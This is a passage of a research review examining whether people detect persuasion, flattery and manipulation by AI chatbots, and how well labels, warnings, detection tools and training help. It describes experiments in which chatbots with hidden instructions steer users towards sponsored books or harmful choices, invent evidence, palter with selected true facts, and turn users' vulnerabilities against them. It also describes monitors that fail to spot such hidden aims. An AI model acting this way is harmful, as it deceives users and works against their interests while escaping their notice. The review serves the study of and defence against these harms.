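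*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how even a careful reasoner could become overconfident. For example, a user might be trying to discover a rule that generates sets of numbers. The true rule is that all the numbers are even, but she suspects they must also go up in twos. An AI trying to be helpful gives her examples that fit her guess, such as 4, 6, 8. She treats them as a fair sample of what the true rule produces.

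If such an example is four times as likely under her guess as under the broader rule, each one multiplies the odds for her guess by four. If she starts at even odds, three examples bring her to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98% confidence. But the AI would have given her those examples whether her guess was right or wrong, so they are no evidence for it. She reasons soundly from the examples but is mistaken about how the AI chose them, and examining her own thoughts would not reveal that mistake.

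In the paper's experiment, 29.5% of participants who received random examples of the true rule discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary GPT model. The random examples sometimes contradicted participants' expectations, giving them a reason to reconsider. Participants who used the sycophantic AI made less progress but became more confident.

People can become more confident in their opinions after talking with a chatbot that isn't especially flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people held discussions with an objective AI, an ordinary one or one of two sycophantic versions. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four versions. Perhaps putting an opinion into words is enough to make people surer of it. Comparing the versions cannot show how much confidence would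 have risen without any AI, but it suggests that flattery did not cause the whole increase.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users trusted and preferred a model that affirmed them, although it could worsen their judgement of social situations. A friendlier writing style had no such effect on their judgement. People who watch for gushing compliments may therefore miss the influence of an AI that takes their side in a neutral tone.

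Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* and conclude that sycophantic chatbots can make people more convinced that they are right in ways they may not notice. There is better evidence that people become more convinced than that they fail to notice it. A person may enjoy a chatbot's support and trust it, but still know that it has made them more certain.

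People sometimes recognise that an AI is agreeing too readily. In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, at least half of those who talked with a chatbot rated its sycophancy at the midpoint of the scale or higher. Participants rated the personalised version as no more sycophantic than the standard one, even though the personalised version shifted its position somewhat further. But a person could notice that an AI is agreeable without noticing how it has affected their own confidence.

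Some users have noticed both the flattery and its effect on them, though often late. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' posts about ChatGPT, describes people who realised that their confidence in their work had rested on flattery. They lost motivation and began to doubt whether the work was any good. These posts show that people can notice this influence, but not how often they do, because users who never notice it have nothing to post about.

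A better test would randomly assign people to talk with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot and later ask them how confident they had been beforehand. If the agreeable chatbot's users recalled higher initial confidence than the neutral chatbot's users did, this would suggest that the first group had not noticed part of the increase in their confidence.

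## Whether people can tell manipulation from persuasion

If the woman who moved to 55 on assisted dying realises that the chatbot changed her mind, she still has to decide whether to keep her new view. That depends on whether the chatbot persuaded her fairly or manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish the two, so the same conversation can count as manipulation under one definition and fair persuasion under another.

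### What counts as manipulation

The technology ethicists Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe online manipulation as hidden influence. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) use this idea in their experiments with chatbots in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They define a manipulator as someone who pursues an aim that the other person has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect, and a persuader as someone who argues openly for a position.

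Other accounts emphasise that manipulators exploit a person's weaknesses, such as loneliness, fear of missing out, or a habit of accepting the first option offered. Susser and his co-authors also include this in their account.

In the philosopher Robert Noggle's view, manipulation puts someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. Drawing on this view, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny.

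Under all of these accounts, a chatbot acts wrongly if it invents a secret deadline to frighten someone into buying. The accounts differ on two other cases. In one, a firm that would profit from legal assisted dying secretly instructs a chatbot to promote it, and the chatbot tells the woman a true and relevant fact about safeguards. In the other, a chatbot tells her openly that it wants her support and then describes a patient's painful death in detail.

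| Manipulation is... | True fact, hidden motive | Open emotional appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Exploiting a weakness | Only if it relies on one, such as her ignorance of the other side | Only if it targets one, such as a recent bereavement |
| Bypassing or impairing reason | Only if it leaves her with a false picture | Only if the emotion doesn't fit the facts or stops her thinking |

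The woman can check the true fact, but what she should conclude from it depends on how the chatbot chose it. Say there are ten equally good facts about assisted dying, five on each side, and the chatbot mentions four, all in favour. An impartial adviser who picked four at random would do this about 2% of the time, since only five of the 210 possible selections are all in favour. If the woman thinks the chatbot is impartial, she can reasonably infer that most of the facts favour legalisation. But the firm's chatbot would have mentioned four favourable facts whatever the balance was, so she can't learn the balance from its selection.

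In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The researchers call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

The emotional appeal is also difficult, because whether a description of suffering distorts the woman's judgement depends on how much suffering ought to count. Someone who thinks suffering should decide the question will say the description showed her what is at stake, while someone more worried about pressure on vulnerable patients will say it kept her from weighing anything else. So using Noggle's account to separate manipulation from persuasion on a moral question sometimes requires taking a side on that question.

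A workable definition, drawn from each account, is that manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness instead of offering reasons the person can assess. A hidden motive alone does not meet this definition. If the woman would have been just as convinced after learning who paid for the chatbot, the secrecy made no difference and the fact persuaded her fairly. The secrecy mattered if knowing would have led her to ask what the chatbot had left out.

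The definition of manipulation doesn't depend on whether the person ends up with a better opinion. Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome, because a manipulator can steer someone towards a sensible decision or fail to influence them at all. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is narrower, and prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

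### Noticing the push, the motive and the method

Someone talking with a chatbot might be able to tell whether it is trying to influence her, whose interests it serves, or whether its methods are fair. She could easily get one of these right and the others wrong.

In an example from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an airline customer asks a company's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and adds that money is extremely tight. With no special instructions, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. After the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it strongly recommended the voucher and cited her tight finances as the reason. The customer can't see that instruction, though she can see that the assistant favours the voucher and, if she thinks about it, that being short of money is a reason to take the larger sum.

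The researchers collected 619,600 replies of this kind from 15 models and had two people label 300 of them. The two agreed closely on whether a reply pushed a particular option (0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.69). Unfair means are harder to recognise than pressure, even for careful readers who know what to look for.

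Software also had trouble. Programs trained on labelled examples recognised exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and language models without that training averaged 62% at best. Identifying the motive was harder. When the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, the trained programs ranked a reply with a goal above one without only 53% of the time. Training them on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%, but ordinary customers don't have such training.

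A push also doesn't prove that an assistant has a hidden goal. The nine open-source models in the study pushed the option in question in 54.1% of replies when told to and in 13.9% when not. If one assistant in ten had such a goal, only about 30% of pushes would come from those assistants, so a customer who suspected every push would usually be wrong.

An AI can also influence people without a hidden instruction to do so. In *The AI's Poker Face*, a version of GPT-4o with no assigned position still moved opinions in a pro-feminist direction during spoken conversations about feminism. A participant looking for someone with a motive would not have found one, even though her opinion might have changed.

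### A shopping assistant with something to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice that an AI is steering them. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book to receive after the study from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants.

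Some participants used a search engine that listed sponsored books first. The others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, while another was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. In a later experiment, the researchers tested a persuasive chatbot with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another that was told to conceal its intent.

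Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who had were asked to name the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of named books that were sponsored, with people who reported no bias counted as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
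| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that conceals its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who used the ordinary persuading chatbot reported any bias. Of the books these users named, 80.1% were sponsored, so those who became suspicious usually suspected the right books.

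Some people who didn't report bias had no reason to, because the chatbot had not changed their choice. Even with the neutral chatbot, 26.8% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with the persuasive one. Persuasion must therefore have changed the choice of at least 61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4% of people. Only 22.3% reported bias, so at least 34.4 − 22.3 = 12.1% were swayed without reporting it, leaving sampling error aside. The real share is probably much larger, because some people who noticed the bias will have resisted it. For the concealing chatbot, the same calculation gives (40.7 − 26.8) − 14.6 = −0.7%, so the figures don't prove that it swayed anyone without their noticing, though it very likely did.

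A few people suspect bias whatever they are using. The published scores imply that about 12% of those who used the search engine and 10% of those who used the neutral chatbot reported bias, though the books they named were sponsored much less often. Some of the 22.3% who reported bias would probably have done so without any persuasion.

People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often when they saw the warning and labels, but chance could explain the difference. Judging by the published margins of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The comparison is also weaker than the others because the labelled version ran in the later experiment, about three weeks after the unlabelled one.

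The labelled version also casts some doubt on the detection score. Everyone who used that version had read that the chatbot would promote certain books, and could see which ones, but the average score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Perhaps many also knew which books the chatbot was promoting but didn't consider that bias, just as shoppers don't usually call a shop biased for advertising. If so, the low scores for the other versions may also understate how much people noticed.

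The chatbot's methods help explain why people might miss its influence. It rarely invented facts. It praised sponsored books lavishly and related them to the reader's tastes, but it also described other books flatly and attached more caveats to them. A reader watching for a sales pitch could easily overlook a flat description of another book. The flat descriptions and added caveats had the strongest association with people choosing a sponsored book, but the researchers did not assign the methods at random, so the association may not be causal.

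Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a choice between their book and a dollar. About a third kept the book, whichever version they had used. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among users of the persuading chatbots and by 1.2 points among users of the search engine, a drop that could be due to chance. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it, which suggests that the chatbots had aroused some real interest, though these people could still object to how they were led to choose it.

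The experiment measured choices rather than beliefs. Participants didn't give their opinion of the books before the chatbot described them, so there is no measured change in belief to compare with their reports. Sponsorship was random, so the chatbot wasn't steering people towards books that were worse on average. People may also be less watchful when choosing a free novel than when a chatbot challenges their views on assisted dying.

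### Advice with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the chatbot's aim was against the user's interests. The 233 participants considered imaginary problems about purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four before and after talking with a version of GPT-4o.

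One version of the chatbot tried to help the user. Another had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people moved to a harmful option, how many found the chatbot helpful, and how many mentioned signs of ulterior motives in their comments without being asked.

| Problem and version | Moved to a harmful option | Found it helpful | Mentioned ulterior motives |
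| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases, helpful | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchases, hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchases, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotions, helpful | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotions, hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotions, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

(The article's summary gives slightly different figures for two of the purchase groups, 35.8% for the helpful version and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim.)

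Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. The ratings of helpfulness are weak evidence for this, because a person can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he works on commission. The comments are better evidence, but nobody asked participants about motives, so some may have had suspicions they didn't write down. The problems were also imaginary, so participants had less reason than a real buyer to wonder whom the advice served.

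Giving the chatbot the list of tactics did not make it more successful at changing decisions, but it may have made people more suspicious. In decisions about purchases, 28.9% of people mentioned ulterior motives when the chatbot had the list, compared with 13.2% when it did not. With about 39 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but it would make sense if people notice manipulative techniques more readily than a hidden aim.

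### Whether the tactics give it away

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. People discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that favoured one side. Both versions of the model had a covert goal. The researchers told one to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to deceive people or invent information.

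In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of the eight tactics the researchers looked for, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. But the two versions did not detectably differ in how often they strengthened people's beliefs, reversed them, or got people to act on them by signing a petition or donating money. The tactics helped on one measure in the finance experiments and one in the health experiments.

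People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or sowed doubt about the user's surroundings. People may have recognised the appeals to guilt and resented them, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. The researchers tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the results may be due to chance.

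Shen and colleagues asked whether software that detects manipulation could reveal how much a conversation had changed someone's beliefs. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either benign or harmful, such as promoting risky investments. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that people shifted towards the harmful belief.

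The researchers then applied several published detection methods to the transcripts. Measures of deception and manipulative tactics barely correlated with the size of the belief shift (−0.05 to 0.04). Only an overall rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness did better, with a correlation of 0.137. These correlations may be weak partly because the researchers counted movement in either direction, so a careless second rating looked the same as real persuasion.

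Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript and the person's first rating and asked it to predict the second. Its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones. Some of that correlation may come from the first rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. But a search for tactics probably misses some clues in the transcripts about how much people's ratings change.

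Some people try to guard against manipulation by learning a list of tricks. Spotting a trick shows that the chatbot is using unfair means, but not how much the person's beliefs have changed. Her beliefs may have changed even if she finds no tricks.

### Trusting the wrong chatbot

People might instead rely on their general impression of a chatbot. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, that would have misled participants, who rated the chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory higher than the one debunking it. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.14. They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking with it.

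These ratings may have innocent explanations. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them, and the other chatbot's claims may have been newer to them than the rebuttals. But anyone who relied on these impressions to decide which chatbot to trust would have favoured the wrong one. The preference may not be general, because in the same article's combined analysis of all four experiments, participants rated the debunking chatbot 0.23 standard deviations higher. Either people reacted very differently to the newer models in the fourth experiment, or the article reports that result the wrong way round.

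Approval can also be misleading in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or get them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. Examples included endorsing a user's belief that others were persecuting them, making firm moral judgements about people who weren't present, and writing personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

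Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. For example, a person upset about a quarrel may be grateful when a chatbot tells her that her sister is in the wrong, even though it has only her side of the story. Her approval shows that she liked the answer, but neither she nor the chatbot is in a good position to judge whether it was fair to her sister. The study measured the potential for harm, not whether users' beliefs or values had changed, and some users who approved may have known that they were looking for comfort.

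A pleasant manner may have little to do with persuasion. In *The AI's Poker Face*, GPT-4o was sycophantic in nearly every conversation. Its sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved.

### The case for human vigilance

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier argue that humans have epistemic vigilance, a set of abilities for deciding whom and what to believe. People judge whether a source is competent and well-meaning, and they check whether a claim fits with what they already know. The argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would do better to stop listening. Since people still listen to one another, they must be reasonably good at rejecting what would harm them.

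Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, which may help explain why mass persuasion is so hard. Their own results partly support this. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but not at debunking them. This was partly because it sometimes refused to promote a theory or argued against it. But even when it did as instructed, its case was weaker without false evidence, and its effect on people was only 64% as large as the unrestricted version's.

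Debunking was also more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points towards the debunking chatbot's position, while 7% moved that far towards the promoting chatbot's.

People were even more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share willing to publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Chatbots that promoted the theory increased that share by less than 9 points, and chance could explain the increase. Participants may have worried about their reputations or been less sure of their new belief than their ratings suggested.

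In the same experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, but the others complied. When they were promoting a theory, fact-checking software rated 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims as false, 82.1% of Grok 4's and 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's. These models still raised belief by 16 to 23 points, about as much as they lowered it when debunking. If participants had been good at telling true claims from false ones, a model whose claims were mostly false should have persuaded them far less.

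Sperber and Mercier could reply that the participants had chosen theories they were unsure about. People who know little about a subject can't check new claims against their own knowledge, so they have to rely on the source. Vigilance might work better on familiar subjects. And when Costello and colleagues combined their four experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade than other people, perhaps because experience had taught them caution.

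That caution seems to apply to chatbots in general. In the same analysis, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the chatbot was debunking a conspiracy theory or promoting it. They took into account that the source was an AI, but apparently not what this particular chatbot had been instructed to do. A chatbot with hidden instructions gives users few clues about what those instructions are. A house buyer, by contrast, knows beforehand that the estate agent earns a commission, so she can discount the agent's praise without catching a lie.

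Experience can make up for missing clues if people find out which advice was bad. Someone who buys a poor fitness tracker on a chatbot's recommendation will soon learn to be careful. The woman who now leans towards legal assisted dying will not find out in the same way whether she was badly advised, even if the law changes and she sees the results.

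## What warnings, labels and training change

Researchers have tried using labels, warnings, running commentaries and short courses to let users know in advance that a chatbot may be designed to persuade them. Some of these roughly halve the effect of a persuasive chatbot, while others make no detectable difference.

A large reduction may mean that people became better at noticing influence, or that the researchers told them something they could not have noticed, such as the chatbot's secret instructions. It also matters which arguments people resist. If the chatbot's claims about safeguards were true and relevant, a warning that keeps the woman in the example at 40 has led her to dismiss a good reason to reconsider.

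### Labels that identify an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with a chatbot. Knowing this seems to make little difference to how much the chatbot persuades them.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested four messages written by GPT-4o, each in favour of a different little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the results make a reduction of more than about 2 points unlikely. Of those who saw the AI label,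 94.6% believed that an AI was the author, so participants had not simply ignored it.

People in a live conversation with a chatbot may already know that it is an AI without a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the conversation and a banner during it. Their measured change was 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 in a group without the label. But 98–99% of every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group remembered a label they had never seen.

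In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of people who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message. So the label gave many people new information, but it made no detectable difference. Perhaps people saw no reason to reject evidence and expert opinion just because an AI had presented them.

### Warnings that an AI may be trying to persuade

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added. These stated the position it would argue for and told it to use facts and evidence and to conceal its goal. Measured change in this group was only 6.3 points. The chatbot had no information about who had seen which card, so it could not have argued differently with this group.

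Participants who read the instructions reported 0.49 points more counterarguing on a seven-point scale than those who saw only the AI label. They also found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but no angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no card, so they had not just stopped paying attention. However, they answered the counterarguing question after giving their final opinion, so some may have inferred that they had argued back because their opinion had hardly changed.

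The card told these people how the chatbot would try to persuade them, but didn't make them better at detecting persuasion themselves. Someone with access to the chatbot's instructions had to supply that information. The participants might also have reported less change than had taken place, since few people want to look gullible after reading such a card.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that language models can make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present one side of an issue. The warning gave no details about the particular chatbot, so users had to work out more for themselves. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, warnings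 reduced measured change by 48.1%, with a 95% range of 36.8% to 59.5%.

The second experiment also included a group whose warning said which side the model would take. The general warning reduced movement by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50. Naming the side may well have added nothing, because anyone who reads a few replies can see which side a chatbot is on. But the published test does not rule out that it strengthened or weakened the warning by about 3 points, almost as much as the warning's whole effect.

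Naming the side also does not reveal the motive behind it. Even disclosing a commercial motive may not put people off. When Salvi and colleagues gave book shoppers a warning and "Sponsored" labels, the resulting reduction could have been due to chance.

The 48.1% figure calls for some caution because neither experiment had a control group that talked about something unrelated. The models argued against most participants' starting views, so regression to the mean could account for some of the movement. If ratings moved by 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, and 2 points of each would have occurred without any persuasion, the warning would have cut measured change by half but the change caused by persuasion by two thirds, from 6 points to 2. The comparison between the groups is still sound, so the warning did reduce movement.

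These results are harder to reconcile with the experiment by Costello and colleagues in which telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. People who suspect that an argument about a contested policy is one-sided can usually think of a point for the other side, but someone who has just learned that a rod held up the flag on the Moon may have no good reply, even if she distrusts the source.

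### Warnings about flattery and slanted suggestions

Other warnings describe how a chatbot tends to behave. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as reasonable. One group saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI. A second group's banner added that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and a third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The rest saw no banner.

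The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and rate it as less objective, but did not detectably change how much they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI without reducing its influence.

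The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the title suggests. The warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, though only the first was statistically detectable. The researchers had decided beforehand that a reduction of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the results for both warnings are compatible with reductions of up to about 0.2. The warnings may have changed both things a little, or only the ratings of the chatbot.

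The banners also did not make people feel less understood or cared for. A person can know that a friend always takes her side and still feel better about what she did after talking to him. And someone who reads that a chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong can easily decide that she was right this time.

Warnings seem to have failed altogether for people who wrote with a biased assistant. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her co-authors told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither approach reduced the shift in participants' attitudes, and co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped." Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work because similar ones had helped people resist misinformation.

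Explaining the bias afterward failed even though it gave people a chance to correct themselves. They knew the suggestions had been biased, but to undo the effect they would also have had to work out how far their opinions had moved. A warning beforehand may not help much more if the writing itself changes people's attitudes, because they would have to look for flaws in their own essays rather than in a chatbot's argument.

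More hopefully, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant after learning about values that an AI may have. This result concerns how much people use an assistant rather than what they think. Using fewer suggestions may not protect a writer's opinions, since Williams-Ceci and her co-authors found that opinions shifted even among people who accepted none.

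### Naming tactics during the conversation

A warning before a conversation cannot show people which replies to distrust. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that identifies a chatbot's tactics and hidden aims during the conversation.

The researchers recruited 488 Americans, who rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought eight statements were and how confident they were in each rating. The software then let each person choose from topics on which their belief and confidence were low. Participants sent seven to ten messages to a version of Google's Gemini with secret instructions to promote a harmful belief. For example, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to take large financial risks.

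Of the participants, 238 were randomly assigned to use DISARM and 250 to go without it. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, then a short tutorial. From then on, a tag appeared under each reply that contained a manipulative tactic and identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic (such as flattery or an appeal to authority), how it might work on the reader and what aim it might serve. A summary of the whole conversation counted the tactics and aims, and appeared in full at the end, just before participants rated their belief again.

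| | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement towards the harmful belief (points out of 100) | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Rise in confidence (points out of 100) | 11.15 | 10.73 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of the advice as biased (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

After allowing for differences between topics, people with DISARM moved 12.1 points less, with a 95% range of 7.9 to 16.3. This is one of the largest reductions from any of these interventions. Part of the remaining 3.30 points may not be persuasion, because the software steered people towards topics they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when measured again (regression to the mean).

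The same tendency probably explains some of the rise in confidence, which was about 11 points in both groups. People who moved 15 points towards a harmful belief gained as much confidence in their answer, on average, as people who barely moved, so people can learn very little about whether they have been misled from how sure they feel.

DISARM showed users the tactic and aim that the chatbot's software had to choose before writing each reply, so users did not have to detect these themselves. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics and aims in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 out of a possible 1). A language model's labels hardly matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). A company that wants to manipulate its customers is unlikely to publish its chatbot's plans, so DISARM shows what people can do with nearly perfect information rather than what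 a product could offer today.

Still, the tags may have helped some people understand something they had half noticed. In an earlier round of 12 interviews, one person said the chatbot had seemed to be pushing, but it was unclear how until the tags appeared. That version of the chatbot used more obvious methods, and the researchers made it subtler for the experiment.

People who knew about the manipulation usually did not confront it. DISARM users showed no resistance in 40.5% of their 1,927 messages. They disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4%, for example by asking for sources, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less tended to move further (a correlation of 0.28), though they may have resisted less because they already found the advice convincing.

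Smith and colleagues also asked everyone to write whether their opinion had changed and why, but did not include the answers in their analysis. Those answers could show whether people who had moved 15 points knew that they had moved, and whether DISARM made felt change more accurate or only reduced the amount of change there was to notice. The experiment shows that people can use reliable tags, but not that they learn to spot the tactics themselves. A second conversation without the tags would test that.

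### An alarm that works from the text alone

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic warning. A separate language model read each exchange and looked for five kinds of manipulation, without access to the chatbot's plans. When it flagged one, a cartoon dog beside the conversation barked and a message named the suspected manipulation.

The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation on social media. At ten set points, the chatbot gave a manipulative reply. In one, it described a hotel warmly but gave only a single flat sentence to a nearby one that was cheaper and had better reviews. Participants without the dog followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7% for those who saw warnings they could dismiss.

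Requiring people to write a reply to each warning before continuing lowered the rate only to 63.0%, and chance could explain that reduction. Explaining the five kinds of manipulation beforehand did not detectably help, even when participants practised by writing a manipulative message themselves. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The dog also had no detectable effect on how aware of manipulation they said they were. Poonsiriwong and colleagues take this as a sign that noticing manipulation and resisting it are separate. They may be right, but participants might also have seen no point in flagging a message that the dog had already barked at.

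The difference between noticing flattery and resisting it also depends on what counts as giving in. People flagged only 4% of the flattering replies and followed the suggestions in 77% of them, but a suggestion that comes with a compliment can still be good. The dog may have made people more discerning or just more reluctant, and telling which would require knowing whether they also turned down more of the chatbot's ordinary advice.

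### Teaching people how language models work

Training has an advantage over an alarm because people can take it with them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a roughly 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose between responses to earn a reward. They also see examples of stereotypes and manipulation, and produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

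The final analysis covered 274 Americans, who either took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three chatbots. The first asked for donations to a children's charity, the second tried to get money out of people by any means, and the third recommended hotels and favoured some as "Featured". No real money was involved, but the researchers asked people to behave as if it were.

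The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which does not mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. If half of those who watched the video had been persuaded (odds of 1 to 1), the tutorial would have lowered the odds to 0.58 to 1, or about 37% of people. This estimate is very uncertain, and the share could be anywhere from about 26% to 49%.

Fan and colleagues expected the tutorial to work by improving people's knowledge of AI. It raised their scores on a questionnaire about their own AI skills, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video, so the drop in trust doesn't explain the difference either. The tutorial may have taught something the questionnaire didn't measure, or its lessons about persuasion may have warned people to expect a persuasive chatbot.

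People who took the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more persuasive than people who didn't take it (5.23 out of 7 compared with 4.44), though fewer of them chose a hotel it favoured. They may have become better at recognising persuasion, or they may have admired a technique they had just learned about. This mismatch is another reason not to treat persuasiveness ratings as a measure of felt change.

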